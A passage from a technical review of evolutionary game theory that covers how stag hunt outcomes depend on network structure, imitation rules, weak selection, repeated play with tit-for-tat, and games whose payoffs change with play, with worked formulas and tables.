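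This argument depends on the two stag players happening to meet. The probability that two given players meet is 1 in 99 in a population of 100, and 1 in 9,999 in a population of 10,000. If they miss each other, both earn S and the players who revise go back to hare. The delay doesn't matter if mistakes are vanishingly rare, because there is no limit on how long the process can run, but it could matter with a fixed error rate. In *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, Miękisz found that the long-run outcome under random matching depends on population size and the rate of mistakes.

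### Copying on a ring

Stag hunters who are neighbours on a ring meet each other without relying on chance. *Altruists, Egoists, and Hooligans in a Local Interaction Model* (Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked, 1998) studies a harder case for cooperation, in which a player gets a lower payoff from altruism than from egoism, whatever the neighbours do. Altruists still survive if they are grouped together, because the benefits then go mostly to other altruists, whose relatively high payoffs lead others to imitate them.

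Their players compare the average income of each action among the people they can see. Ille, in *The Dynamics of Norms and Conventions Under Local Interactions and Imitation*, restates their result for coordination games. With one neighbour on each side, and in the notation used here, stag wins if two conditions hold:

- 2(R + S) > T + 3P
- 3R + S > 2(T + P)

The first condition determines whether a hare hunter at the border between a stag group and a hare group switches to stag. Its stag neighbour earns R + S, while the two hare hunters it can see, itself and the next one along, earn T + P and 2P. In the running game, the stag neighbour earns 0.35 and the hare hunters average 0.325, so the border player switches by a narrow margin. The second condition keeps the stag hunter on the other side of the border from switching to hare, and the running game meets it easily. In the safe-hare game,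 the stag neighbour earns 20 and the hare hunters average 26, so the border hare hunter does not switch. If T = P, the first condition can never hold in a game where hare is risk-dominant.

Weidenholzer summarises work with Alós-Ferrer in which players copy the highest earner they can see instead of the action with the best average payoff. This reverses the running game's result. A hare hunter at the border compares its stag neighbour's 0.35 with its own 0.65 and keeps hunting hare. Two adjacent hare hunters therefore survive among stag hunters, and each later mistake at their edge adds another, so the population can drift to all hare one mistake at a time. Two adjacent stag hunters among hare hunters earn 0.35 each, see neighbours earning 0.65 and switch to hare. Hare, the risk-dominant action, is therefore the only stochastically stable one when each player has one neighbour on each side.

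With k neighbours on each side, a group of 2k stag hunters can have members near its middle who meet only one hare hunter. These members earn (2k − 1)R + S. The hare hunters at the edge can see them and earn k(T + P) themselves. Stag spreads from such a group if

k ≥ (R − S) / (2R − T − P).

The right-hand side is 1.22 in the running game and 1.43 in the safe-hare game, so two neighbours on each side are enough in both. At most four simultaneous mistakes are then needed to reach all stag, and at least one mistake for every four players is needed to leave it, or 26 on a ring of 101. Every stag hunt has some neighbourhood size beyond which all stag is stochastically stable, if the ring is long enough.

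In a later model the same two economists separated the people a player meets from those the player can observe. If players see even slightly further than they interact, the condition on payoffs disappears. Among 2k + 1 adjacent stag hunters, the one in the middle meets only stag hunters and earns the highest possible income. Some hare hunters outside the group can see that player and copy it, so the group grows and the process repeats. Stag spreads whatever q* is, without the limit of one half that applies under best response.

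This result extends to irregular networks. Everyone hunting stag is the only stochastically stable outcome if the network contains more non-overlapping neighbourhoods than there are players in its smallest neighbourhood. A 100 by 100 lattice with eight neighbours per player meets this condition because it contains 1,089 non-overlapping three-by-three neighbourhoods, each with nine players.

### Wide neighbourhoods on a lattice

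Ille applied the copy-the-best rule to a square lattice with eight neighbours and joined edges, where all players revise at once and nobody makes mistakes. His conditions become simple when written in R, S, T and P. If stag starts out rare but includes at least one player with five stag neighbours, stag takes over when

5R + 3S > 8P.

This condition compares a stag hunter on a straight edge with a hare hunter who meets only hare hunters. If both actions start out in groups of similar size, the condition loosens to 7R + S > 8P, because a stag hunter who touches only the corner of a hare rectangle has seven stag neighbours. The hare hunter at the corner copies that player, and the rectangle gradually disappears. The running game satisfies both conditions. The safe-hare game satisfies the second (140 > 104) but narrowly fails the first (100 < 104). Two games with the same q* can therefore end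 in different conventions from the same unbalanced start.

Ille then simulated larger neighbourhoods. When players both met and observed people further away, the population more often ended up at the risk-dominant action. Larger neighbourhoods helped stag on the ring because mistakes there continue indefinitely and eventually produce whatever group of stag players is needed for stag to spread, whereas in Ille's model that group must be present at the start.

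Stag is unlikely to spread when neighbourhoods are wide. A player who meets many others at random earns close to the average payoff for its action, and hare, the risk-dominant action, has the higher average. Most players therefore switch to hare in the first round. A stag group must also be larger to survive this round when neighbourhoods are wider. For the payoffs Ille used, a group counted as large enough if one of its members had 5 stag neighbours when neighbourhoods reached one step, 13 at two steps, 29 at three and 47 at four. Large populations are more likely to contain such a group by chance, and in the simulations they reached all stag more often than small ones.

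The distance players could see had a separate effect. Hare did best when players met people over a wide area but copied only those close by. Ille cites the economist Samuel Bowles's example of farmers in the Indian village of Palanpur, who sow later than would be best for all of them. If only one farmer sows early, birds eat the seed. The birds feed over a large area, but farmers see the results only on nearby fields.

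### When payoffs matter only a little

Copying the best earner is an extreme rule, because even a tiny difference in payoff decides who is copied. At the other extreme, called weak selection, payoffs only slightly change the odds of who copies whom, which makes exact formulas possible.

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, gave each player a fitness of 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is close to zero. With w = 0.01 in the running game, a stag hunter with four stag neighbours has a fitness of 1.03, and a hare hunter with four hare neighbours has 0.99. They studied a large network in which everyone has k neighbours, k is at least 3, and short loops are rare, as in a random regular network. One player at a time changes its action, by one of these rules:

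- **Death-birth:** a random player gives up its action and takes that of a neighbour, with probabilities proportional to the neighbours' fitness.
- **Imitation:** the same, except that the player's own action competes too. (This is a narrower use of the word than for the whole family of copying rules.)
- **Pairwise comparison:** a random player looks at one random neighbour and adopts its action with a probability slightly above one half if the neighbour earned more, and slightly below if it earned less.

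Under a fourth rule, birth-death, a player chosen with probability proportional to its fitness passes its action to a random neighbour. This rule leads to the same equation as pairwise comparison.

Their method, pair approximation, tracks how often neighbours share an action and ignores any direct influence from players two steps away. They found that the share of stag hunters follows the replicator equation of a well-mixed population, but for a changed game. The network raises S by an amount Δ and lowers T by the same amount:

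- death-birth: Δ = [(k + 1)(R − P) − (T − S)] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)]
- imitation: Δ = [(k + 3)(R − P) − 3(T − S)] / [(k + 3)(k − 2)]
- pairwise comparison: Δ = [(R − P) − (T − S)] / (k − 2)

The death-birth and imitation formulas are easy to mix up, but they give different results in the donation game, where a cooperator gives up c so that the partner gains b. The payoffs are R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0, and cooperation spreads if S + Δ exceeds P. This condition becomes b/c > k with the death-birth formula and b/c > k + 2 with the imitation formula, as Ohtsuki and Nowak report. Under pairwise comparison Δ is negative, so cooperation never spreads.

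For a stag hunt, the new threshold is (P − S − Δ) / (R − T + P − S). The two worked examples no longer have the same threshold on the network.

| Update rule | Running game, k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Safe-hare game, k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | none | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Imitation | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

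In the running game with four neighbours and an even split at the start, the population moves to all stag under death-birth or imitation updating. Under pairwise comparison it moves to all hare, as it would without a network. With three neighbours and death-birth updating, S + Δ is slightly above P, so all hare is no longer stable and stag spreads even from a tiny share. The network helps stag much less in the safe-hare game, which ends in all hare under all three rules from an even split with four neighbours. As k grows, Δ shrinks and every entry returns to 0.65.

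### Why the rules pull in opposite directions

Copying produces clusters even when payoffs have no effect, because a player and the neighbour it has just copied share an action. If x is the share of stag hunters in the population, Ohtsuki and Nowak's equations give the chance that a neighbour hunts stag as

- [(k − 2)x + 1] / (k − 1) for a stag hunter
- (k − 2)x / (k − 1) for a hare hunter.

With four neighbours and x = 0.5, these are 2/3 and 1/3, so stag hunters have more stag-hunting neighbours than hare hunters do. Whether this helps them depends on whom they compete with.

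Under pairwise comparison, a stag hunter competes with a neighbouring hare hunter, so each has the other as one of its k neighbours. With the formulas above for the other k − 1 neighbours, both players expect exactly (k − 2)x + 1 stag neighbours. Clustering therefore gives the stag hunter no advantage over its rival, and both players' expected share of stag neighbours is closer to one half than x is. At x = 0.65 with four neighbours, both expect 2.3 stag neighbours, a share of 0.575, and stag loses. They reach the 0.65 share that stag needs, or 2.6 neighbours, only at x = 0.80. If stag is risk-dominant, the same effect helps it: a threshold of 0.4 falls to 0.3.

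Under death-birth updating, neighbours of the player who gives up its action compete to have their own action copied. On a network without short loops, two competitors are not neighbours of each other and share only that player as a neighbour. Among its other neighbours, a competing stag hunter has on average one more stag hunter than a competing hare hunter does. At the threshold of 0.28, the stag hunter has on average 1.95 stag neighbours out of four and the hare hunter 0.95, and both earn about 0.62. The stag hunter would earn 1.27 by hunting hare in the same place, so a best responder would switch. But under this rule players do not compare what they could earn, so stag can spread through positions where it is the worse choice.

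Imitation updating falls in between, because the revising player's own action competes with those of its neighbours. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* gives an equation with a similar comparison for games with more than two players, where an action becomes more common when its users earn more than the players one step away.

### One number for the network and the rule

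Often the main question is which action has the larger basin of attraction, or equivalently whether the threshold is below one half. Tarnita and colleagues argued in 2009 that one number, the structure coefficient σ, is enough to answer it under weak selection. Stag is the favoured action if

σR + S > T + σP.

The coefficient σ weights meetings between players with the same action relative to meetings between players with different actions. With σ = 1 the condition is risk dominance, and as σ grows it approaches R > P, which is payoff dominance. Putting Ohtsuki and Nowak's formulas into the condition that the threshold is below one half gives σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1) for death-birth updating on large networks, (k + 3)/(k + 1) for imitation and 1 for pairwise comparison.

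Equivalently, stag is favoured if σ exceeds (T − S)/(R − P). This ratio is 1.3 in the running game and about 1.86 in the safe-hare game. Under death-birth updating, stag is therefore favoured with up to seven neighbours in the running game, but only up to three in the safe-hare game.

In 2017 Allen and colleagues extended the death-birth result to any network. Their formula uses random walks, which step from player to player along randomly chosen links. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average times two walks take to meet if they start at opposite ends of a random path of one, two and three steps. Then σ = (t₂ + t₃ − t₁)/(t₁ + t₂ − t₃). These times matter because a player's action can be traced back through the neighbour it copied, the neighbour that player copied, and so on, and two players whose trails meet have the same action.

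Biologists describe the same effects in terms of relatedness, the extent to which neighbours carry copies of the same inherited trait. Relatives who help each other may also compete for the same places. Van Cleve and Lehmann (2013), in *Stochastic stability and the evolution of coordination in spatially structured populations*, combine relatedness and this competition in a scaled relatedness, κ, between −1 and 1. It measures how much a neighbour's behaviour counts, relative to an individual's own, in determining which traits spread. In their model σ equals (1 + κ)/(1 − κ), so positive κ favours the payoff-dominant action and negative κ works against it.

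Their values of κ depend on whether the payoffs affect fertility or survival. On a large lattice where each site has k neighbours and all offspring move to a neighbouring site, κ is 1/k if the payoffs affect fertility, which gives the death-birth value of σ. If the payoffs affect survival, κ is practically zero, σ is 1, and hare wins the running game. For many groups of N individuals with migration rate m and payoffs that affect fertility, κ is (1 − m)/(N + 1 − m). With 10 percent migration, σ is about 1.36 for groups of five, which is enough to favour stag in the running game, and about 1.18 for groups of ten, which is too low.

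Van Cleve and Lehmann also found that the action with the larger basin of attraction is not always stochastically stable. In a well-mixed population with R = 2, S = 0.55, T = 1.5 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.47, so stag is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but all hare is the stochastically stable outcome. Selection depends on relative fitness, and everyone has few offspring when nearly all hunt hare. A given payoff disadvantage therefore removes stag hunters faster there than an equal advantage spreads them when nearly all hunt stag. With more than two players per game and strongly negative κ, the population settles on a mixture of stag and hare.

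### Lattices in three or more dimensions

Pair approximation ignores short loops, which are common in lattices. Durrett (2014), in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, proved results without this approximation for infinite lattices of at least three dimensions. The proofs again assume that payoffs have only a small effect on who copies whom.

On a large enough scale, the local share of stag hunters then changes smoothly in space and time. Diffusion evens out differences between neighbouring regions, and within each region the share follows the replicator equation for a game with S raised and T lowered, much as Ohtsuki and Nowak found. Under death-birth updating σ is again (k + 1)/(k − 1), and under birth-death updating it is 1.

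The long-run result on a lattice differs from that on a random network. In a stag hunt, stag takes over the lattice if the threshold of the changed game is below one half, and hare does if it is above. The theorem has no condition on the initial share of stag hunters, because somewhere on an infinite lattice they will be common by chance, and if stag is favoured, those regions expand. Lee and Valentinyi's theorem for best response also has no such condition, but the favoured action may be different.

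In the running game with six neighbours, death-birth updating and 20 percent stag hunters at the start, the threshold on a random regular network is 0.45, so the population ends up all hare. On a cubic lattice, where each player also has six neighbours, σ is 1.4, which exceeds the 1.3 needed, so stag takes over. If each player also interacts with the diagonal neighbours, making 26 in all, σ falls to 1.08 and hare takes over.

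Durrett's proof does not cover rings or square lattices, because it starts from a lasting local mixture of strategies, which copying without regard to payoffs does not produce in one or two dimensions. There, the trails of copying traced back from any two players eventually meet, so uniform regions keep growing. In three dimensions, the trails meet for only about a third of neighbouring pairs, so the mixture lasts.

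### What weak selection leaves out

The rule σR + S > T + σP shows which action is favoured, but not by how much. In a finite population with very small w, chance decides most outcomes, and the favoured action may be only slightly more common over time. Weak-selection analysis also does not apply to the rule that opened this section, copying the best earner. That rule uses only the ranking of incomes, so shrinking all payoff differences by the same factor does not change what players do.

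In Durrett's formula, σ depends on the neighbourhood only through the probability that two random steps lead back to the start, which is 1/k when all k neighbours count equally. The clustering coefficient therefore does not affect σ, although Roca and colleagues find that clustering matters in simulations with strong selection.

Ohtsuki and Nowak expected their equation to remain a good approximation for many games under stronger selection. Durrett compared his results with Christoph Hauert's simulations on a square lattice with death-birth updating, in which payoffs had a large effect. He found the same overall pattern, including a sharp change from all stag to all hare as the payoffs vary. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Roca and colleagues calculated that Hauert's simulations with random update rules ran for less than a tenth of the time the populations needed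 to settle.

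## Theory: repeated meetings with the same neighbours

In the models described so far, players use one action against all their neighbours, whatever each neighbour did before. But neighbours on a lattice meet many times, so a player can respond to each of them separately. This matters most in the prisoner's dilemma, which can become a stag hunt over a series of meetings. The threshold for cooperation in that stag hunt falls as the series gets longer.

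### Tit-for-tat against always-defect

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007), in *Direct reciprocity on graphs*, take the simplest case. Two players play the donation game, with cost c and benefit b. After each round they play again with probability δ, so they play 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Each player follows one of two strategies. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Always-defect never cooperates. The expected payoffs over the whole series are

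- R = (b − c)/(1 − δ) for tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat, because both cooperate in every round
- S = −c for tit-for-tat against always-defect, because it cooperates only once
- T = b for always-defect against tit-for-tat
- P = 0 for always-defect against itself.

With tit-for-tat as stag and always-defect as hare, this is a stag hunt if R exceeds T, which requires δ > c/b. The threshold is then

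q* = c / [(b − c)/(1 − δ) − b + c] = c(1 − δ) / (δ(b − c)).

A longer series raises R but leaves S at −c, because a tit-for-tat player loses to a defector only in the first round. For b = 3 and c = 1, the formula becomes q* = (1 − δ)/(2δ).

| δ | Expected rounds | R | q* | What happens at this value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | Above it, the game is a stag hunt |
| 0.435 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0.65 | Same threshold as the running game |
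| 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 | Above it, tit-for-tat is risk-dominant |
| 4/7 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 3/8 | From here, tit-for-tat can spread by best response on the 8-neighbour lattice |
| 2/3 | 3 | 6 | 1/4 | From here, it can also do so on the 4-neighbour lattice |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 0.06 | Tit-for-tat needs about 6 percent of a well-mixed population |

The two lattice rows use Morris's contagion thresholds and assume that players choose a strategy for the whole series, given their neighbours' strategies. At δ = 2/3, one tit-for-tat neighbour out of four makes tit-for-tat worthwhile, so two adjacent tit-for-tat players can convert an infinite lattice. In a well-mixed population with the same payoffs, tit-for-tat spreads only if more than a quarter of all players already use it. Because q* is above zero for every δ below 1, tit-for-tat never spreads in a well-mixed population from a vanishingly small share.

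A finite population can still cross the threshold by chance. If selection is weak and the population size N is large, a single tit-for-tat player has a greater than 1/N chance of taking over when q* is below 1/3. A player whose strategy has no effect on payoffs has a chance of 1/N. In the example, q* is below 1/3 when δ is above 0.6.

### Repetition when players copy

Ohtsuki and Nowak put these payoffs into their replicator equation for networks, described in the previous section. For b = 3 and c = 1, the equation gives the following minimum values of δ.

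| Tit-for-tat | Well mixed | Pairwise comparison, k = 4 | Pairwise comparison, k = 8 | Death-birth, k = 4 | Death-birth, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| resists a few defectors | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| has the larger basin of attraction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| beats 1/N as a single player | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| spreads from a tiny share | never | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

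Under pairwise comparison, the network helps tit-for-tat spread when it is rare, but also makes it easier for defectors to invade once tit-for-tat is common. The condition for risk dominance is unchanged. Tit-for-tat spreads from a tiny share if q* is below 1/k, which is also Morris's contagion threshold for a branching tree with k neighbours. On networks without short loops, the threshold is therefore the same whether players compare payoffs with one neighbour or best-respond.

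Death-birth updating makes every condition easier to meet. With four neighbours and b/c = 3, tit-for-tat spreads from a tiny share at δ = 0.3. This takes both repetition and death-birth updating. At the same δ in a well-mixed population, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, and without repetition, cooperation under death-birth updating needs b/c above 4.

### Tit-for-tat on a ring and a lattice

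Ten years earlier, *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population* (Nakamaru, Matsuda and Iwasa, 1997) studied the same two strategies with payoffs that strongly affect survival. In each round, mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, defecting against a cooperator 5, and cooperating with a defector 0. The higher a player's total score against its neighbours, the longer it tends to live. When it dies, a copy of a random neighbour takes its site, regardless of that neighbour's score. The model can also describe people who drop an unsuccessful strategy and adopt one from a random neighbour.

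If everyone can meet everyone, tit-for-tat spreads when its share exceeds q*, which is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1) for these payoffs. The game is a stag hunt when δ is above 0.5. On a ring of 500 players with one neighbour on each side, the starting share had almost no influence. Whether tit-for-tat began with 10 or 90 percent of the ring, always-defect took over when δ was below 0.6, and tit-for-tat took over when δ was above 0.6.

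Long runs of players with the same strategy form quickly on the ring, and after that only the players at the borders between runs can change. A tit-for-tat player at a border scores R + S, and the defector facing it scores T + P. At δ = 0.6, both score 9, so they die at the same rate and the border drifts at random. At higher δ, the defector dies sooner on average. Tit-for-tat is risk-dominant exactly when R + S > T + P, so the ring selects the risk-dominant strategy, as it does under best response.

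On the ring, a single tit-for-tat player can start a takeover. At δ = 0.8, the formula for the ring gives it about a 12 percent chance of founding a cluster that never dies out. In the well-mixed population, tit-for-tat would need a starting share of 14 percent to take over.

Between δ = 0.5 and 0.6, however, the ring hurts cooperation. In this range, a tit-for-tat population can resist a few defectors if it is well mixed but not if it is on the ring. To explain this, Nakamaru and colleagues compared two approximations. The mean-field approximation keeps the rule that neighbours fill vacant sites but ignores any tendency of neighbours to play the same strategy. Pair approximation, which Ohtsuki and Nowak also used, accounts for this tendency. The table gives the lowest δ at which a tit-for-tat population resists rare defectors.

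| | Everyone can meet everyone | Neighbours fill vacant sites, no clustering | Neighbours fill vacant sites, with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, 2 neighbours | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Square lattice, 8 neighbours | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The first step raises the requirement because a player can now benefit from harming a neighbour. A defector lowers the score of the tit-for-tat player beside it, that player dies sooner, and the defector may then fill the vacant site. In a well-mixed population, the replacement could come from anywhere. The paper compares this spite to that of *E. coli* strains that produce a toxin to which they are immune. Clustering lowers the requirement, because tit-for-tat players meet each other more often than their share of the population would suggest. With eight neighbours, each player has a smaller chance of filling a vacant site, so spite hinders cooperation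 less.

On the eight-neighbour lattice, pair approximation predicts that always-defect wins from any starting mix when δ is below 0.49, and tit-for-tat wins from any starting mix when δ is above 0.77. Between these values, the winner depends on the starting share of tit-for-tat. Simulations on a 100 by 100 lattice matched these predictions. At δ = 0.6, tit-for-tat won all 50 runs that started with 70 or 90 percent tit-for-tat, and always-defect won when tit-for-tat started at 50 percent or less.

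Nakamaru and colleagues warn that this middle range should vanish on an infinite lattice, where the starting share stops mattering, as in Durrett's theorem. Pair approximation cannot represent large regions that each strategy dominates, so the starting share matters only on lattices of limited size. The two strategies can coexist permanently in *The spatial struggle of tit-for-tat and defect*, where players wander at random and meet only those nearby.

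### Mistakes and other strategies

With only two strategies and no mistakes, the stag hunt describes repeated play exactly. Mistakes weaken tit-for-tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, and they keep taking turns defecting until another mistake changes the pattern. Meanwhile, each earns half as much as under steady cooperation.

Ohtsuki and Nowak consider an endless series in which tit-for-tat players choose the wrong move with probability s. Over time, two such players cooperate half the time each, so R is (b − c)/2 per round however small s is. Against an opponent who always defects without error, a tit-for-tat player cooperates only by mistake, which makes S = −cs and T = bs. The threshold is then

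q* = 2cs / ((b − c)(1 − 2s)).

In an endless series without mistakes, q* would be zero. For b = 3 and c = 1, it is 0.01 at an error rate of 1 percent, 0.125 at 10 percent and one half at 25 percent, where tit-for-tat stops being risk-dominant. Ohtsuki and Nowak also let the error rate rise with the number of partners, since a player with many partners has more to keep track of, so a larger neighbourhood raises the threshold even if geometry plays no part. In *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) examine a related problem, in which a player's experience with one partner affects how it treats another, and find that reciprocity then needs more forgiveness.

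Leaving out other strategies is a more serious problem for the two-strategy analysis. With Nakamaru and colleagues' payoffs, if δ is below 2/3, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns more against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat earns against itself. Tit-for-tat's victory on the ring at δ = 0.62, for example, therefore depends on nobody alternating.

*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) describes how tit-for-tat can lose its protection against always-defect, even at high δ, without any selection against it. While no defectors are present, players who always cooperate earn as much as tit-for-tat players, so they can become common by chance. Always-defect can invade once the share of players who always cooperate exceeds 1 − c/(bδ), which is 63 percent for b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9.

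A population of defectors can change in the same way. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies, does as well among defectors as always-defect. If it becomes common by chance, ordinary tit-for-tat can invade when δ exceeds c/b. These two-step changes are called indirect invasions, and Graser and colleagues prove that every equilibrium in their model is vulnerable to them. The two stable states of the stag hunt are therefore only temporary when players can try any strategy.

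In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) allowed every strategy that a finite automaton (a rule with a limited number of internal states) can carry out. In a well-mixed population, repetition alone produced endless swings between cooperation and defection, with defection much more common. With a small amount of assortment, the tendency to meet players with the same strategy, cooperation reached high levels through conditional strategies.

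The two-strategy game gives an idea of why so little assortment is needed. Suppose that a player meets its own type for certain with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Rare tit-for-tat players then earn more than the surrounding defectors if r(b − c)/(1 − δ) > (1 − r)c, or

r > c(1 − δ) / (b − cδ).

For b = 3 and c = 1, this requires r above 1/3 in a single meeting but only about 0.05 at δ = 0.9. Repetition raises the payoff from each meeting between two cooperators so much that a few extra meetings make up for all the first-round losses. *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity* (Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues, 2013) also found that combining spatial structure with strategies that remember one round raised cooperation across the whole range of two-action games it studied.

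Players can also create assortment by leaving partners who defect. In simulations with 100 players, Graser and colleagues found that the option to leave raised average cooperation by 42 percent over the range of b and δ they tested. But it let a player defect once and move on, so no equilibrium could have everyone cooperating from the first round. New pairs had to begin with one or more rounds of mutual defection before those who stayed together could cooperate.

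### Games that change with play

So far, the payoffs have been the same in every round. In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018) let them depend on earlier play, which makes the series a Markov game with more than one state. In their main two-player example, a player who cooperates gives the partner b₁ in game 1 and a smaller b₂ in game 2. The players are in game 1 only if both cooperated in the previous round, much as a pasture recovers only if nobody overgrazes it.

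The key strategy is win-stay lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. Unlike tit-for-tat, it recovers from a mistaken defection. Both players defect in the next round and then cooperate again.

The same sequence shows when cheating pays in a long series. A player who defects once earns b₁ in that round, nothing in the next, and b₂ − c in the third, after which cooperation in game 1 resumes. Three rounds of steady cooperation would have paid 3(b₁ − c). Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

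2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c.

In a game that never changes, b₁ and b₂ are equal and the condition is b ≥ 2c. If cooperation becomes less valuable after a defection, the condition is easier to meet, because the cheater must play the poorer game before cooperation resumes.

This too has a stag-hunt reading. Against always-defect, win-stay lose-shift cooperates every second round, so the average payoffs per round are R = b₁ − c, S = −c/2, T = b₂/2 and P = 0. R exceeds T exactly when 2b₁ − b₂ exceeds 2c, and the threshold is

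q* = c / (2b₁ − b₂ − c).

With c = 1, b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 1.2, the threshold is 0.56, so always-defect is still risk-dominant. But in simulations with these values, Hilbe and colleagues found that cooperation quickly took over, though there was little of it when either game was played alone. Their players could use any deterministic strategy with a memory of one round, so cooperation could arise in ways that are not possible in a contest between two strategies.

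Hilbe and colleagues also tested all eight ways in which the players' moves can determine the next game. Cooperation evolved only in the two where mutual cooperation leads to game 1 and mutual defection to game 2. The game that follows a one-sided defection made no difference, because win-stay lose-shift players both defect in the next round and earn nothing in either game. In a four-player version, the speed at which the value of cooperation fell mattered more. Cooperation averaged 90 percent if a single defection immediately reduced the value to its lowest level, 77 percent if it fell gradually with the number of defectors, and 15 percent if it never fell. Learning from rewards can produce a similar result, but Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* that this depends on how much the learners explore.

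### Changing games on a network

Hilbe and colleagues needed conditional strategies because their population had no network. Su, McAvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, showed that unconditional cooperators can benefit from changing games if they have fixed neighbours. Each linked pair plays game 1 after mutual cooperation and game 2 after any other outcome. Players copy their neighbours under weak selection.

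Because players rarely change strategy, a neighbouring cooperator and defector usually play game 2, where the defector gains only b₂. The effective payoffs are therefore R = b₁ − c, S = −c, T = b₂ and P = 0. Each game alone is a prisoner's dilemma, but these payoffs form a stag hunt if b₁ − b₂ exceeds c, with q* = c/(b₁ − b₂).

Putting these payoffs into the rule σR + S > T + σP gives the conditions that Su and colleagues derived. With k neighbours and death-birth updating, cooperation is favoured if

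b₁/c > k − ((k − 1)/2) × (b₁ − b₂)/c.

If the two games are the same, the condition is again b/c > k. With 100 neighbours and a difference between the games equal to c, the required ratio falls from 100 to 50.5. Su and colleagues cite a French high school where students had 36 contacts on average, for which the same difference would lower the required ratio from 36 to 18.5. A small loss of value has such a large effect because a cooperator's neighbour may have links to many other cooperators, and all of those links lose value if the neighbour defects.

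Under pairwise comparison and birth-death updating, σ is 1, so the condition is b₁ − b₂ > 2c for any number of neighbours. This is the same as the condition for risk dominance in the effective stag hunt.

The transitions that matter differ from those in Hilbe and colleagues' model. On the network, the game must get worse after one-sided defection, while the transition after mutual defection has almost no effect because two unconditional defectors earn nothing in either game. If one-sided defection leads to the better game and mutual cooperation to the worse one, the required ratio with 100 neighbours rises to 150.5. Updating only the games of players competing for a vacant site weakens the benefit slightly. With pairwise comparison and four neighbours, the required difference rises from 2c to about 2.3c.

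These formulas assume that all players have the same number of neighbours. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis under death-birth updating to networks of any shape. On a star, cooperation cannot evolve in the donation game at any ratio of b to c, but it can if pairs sometimes play a snowdrift game instead, in which one player's effort benefits both. This works because a defecting centre then does badly against defecting neighbours.

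However, Zhang and colleagues found that changing the game in response to the players' actions favours cooperation in donation games, but not in snowdrift games or in public goods games, where the players split whatever a contribution produces.

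## Simulations on lattices

The mathematical results so far mostly cover extreme rules, in which players best-respond, copy the best earner they can see, or barely react to payoffs. Most forms of imitation lie between these, and on two-dimensional lattices researchers usually have to simulate them. Roca and colleagues simulated a wide range of games, networks and update rules, and found that the stag hunt is the game in which lattices help cooperation under every form of imitation they tried.

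### A grid of games

They fixed R at 1 and P at 0, and varied S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2, both in steps of 0.05. This gives a 41 by 41 grid of 1,681 games. Stag hunts make up a quarter of the grid, and the other quarters contain prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games and harmony games. In a harmony game, cooperating is always the better choice.

Each run placed 10,000 players on a lattice with four, six or eight neighbours each, or on a random network with the same number of neighbours per player. Half the players, picked at random, started with stag. Everyone then revised their actions at the same time, for 10,000 rounds. Roca and colleagues ran each game 100 times on each network and recorded the final share of stag hunters. If both actions were still present at the end, they averaged the share over the last 1,000 rounds.

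| Update rule | How a player revises | Effect of lattices in stag hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator rule | Looks at one random neighbour and, if it earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference | Small with 4 neighbours, large with 6 or 8 |
| Multiple replicator rule | Does the same with all neighbours at once, so a change is more likely | Almost the same |
| Moran rule | Copies a neighbour or keeps its own action, with odds proportional to payoffs | Positive but weak |
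| Copying the best | Takes the action of the highest earner among itself and its neighbours | Almost everyone hunts stag with 6 or 8 neighbours |
| Fermi rule | Looks at one random neighbour and copies it with a probability that rises smoothly with the payoff difference | Large or small, depending on how strongly payoffs count |

The benchmark is a well-mixed population that starts evenly split between stag and hare. Stag takes over if q* is below one half. With R = 1 and P = 0, this means T − S < 1, which holds in half of the stag hunts on the grid. In the running game, T − S is 1.3.

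Under the replicator rule, random networks raised the share of stag hunters only a little, and less so when players had more neighbours. The lattice with four neighbours did only slightly better than the random network. The lattices with six or eight neighbours did much better, and only on these are a player's neighbours often neighbours of each other. Roca and colleagues concluded that a lattice differs much from a random network only if it is highly clustered in this way. The same pattern appeared when players copied the best earner, although random networks then helped stag considerably too.

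Under the replicator rule, the benefit did not extend to other games. Lattices made almost no difference in the prisoner's dilemma and reduced cooperation in the snowdrift game. They clearly increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only when players copied their most successful neighbour.

### How a group of stag hunters grows

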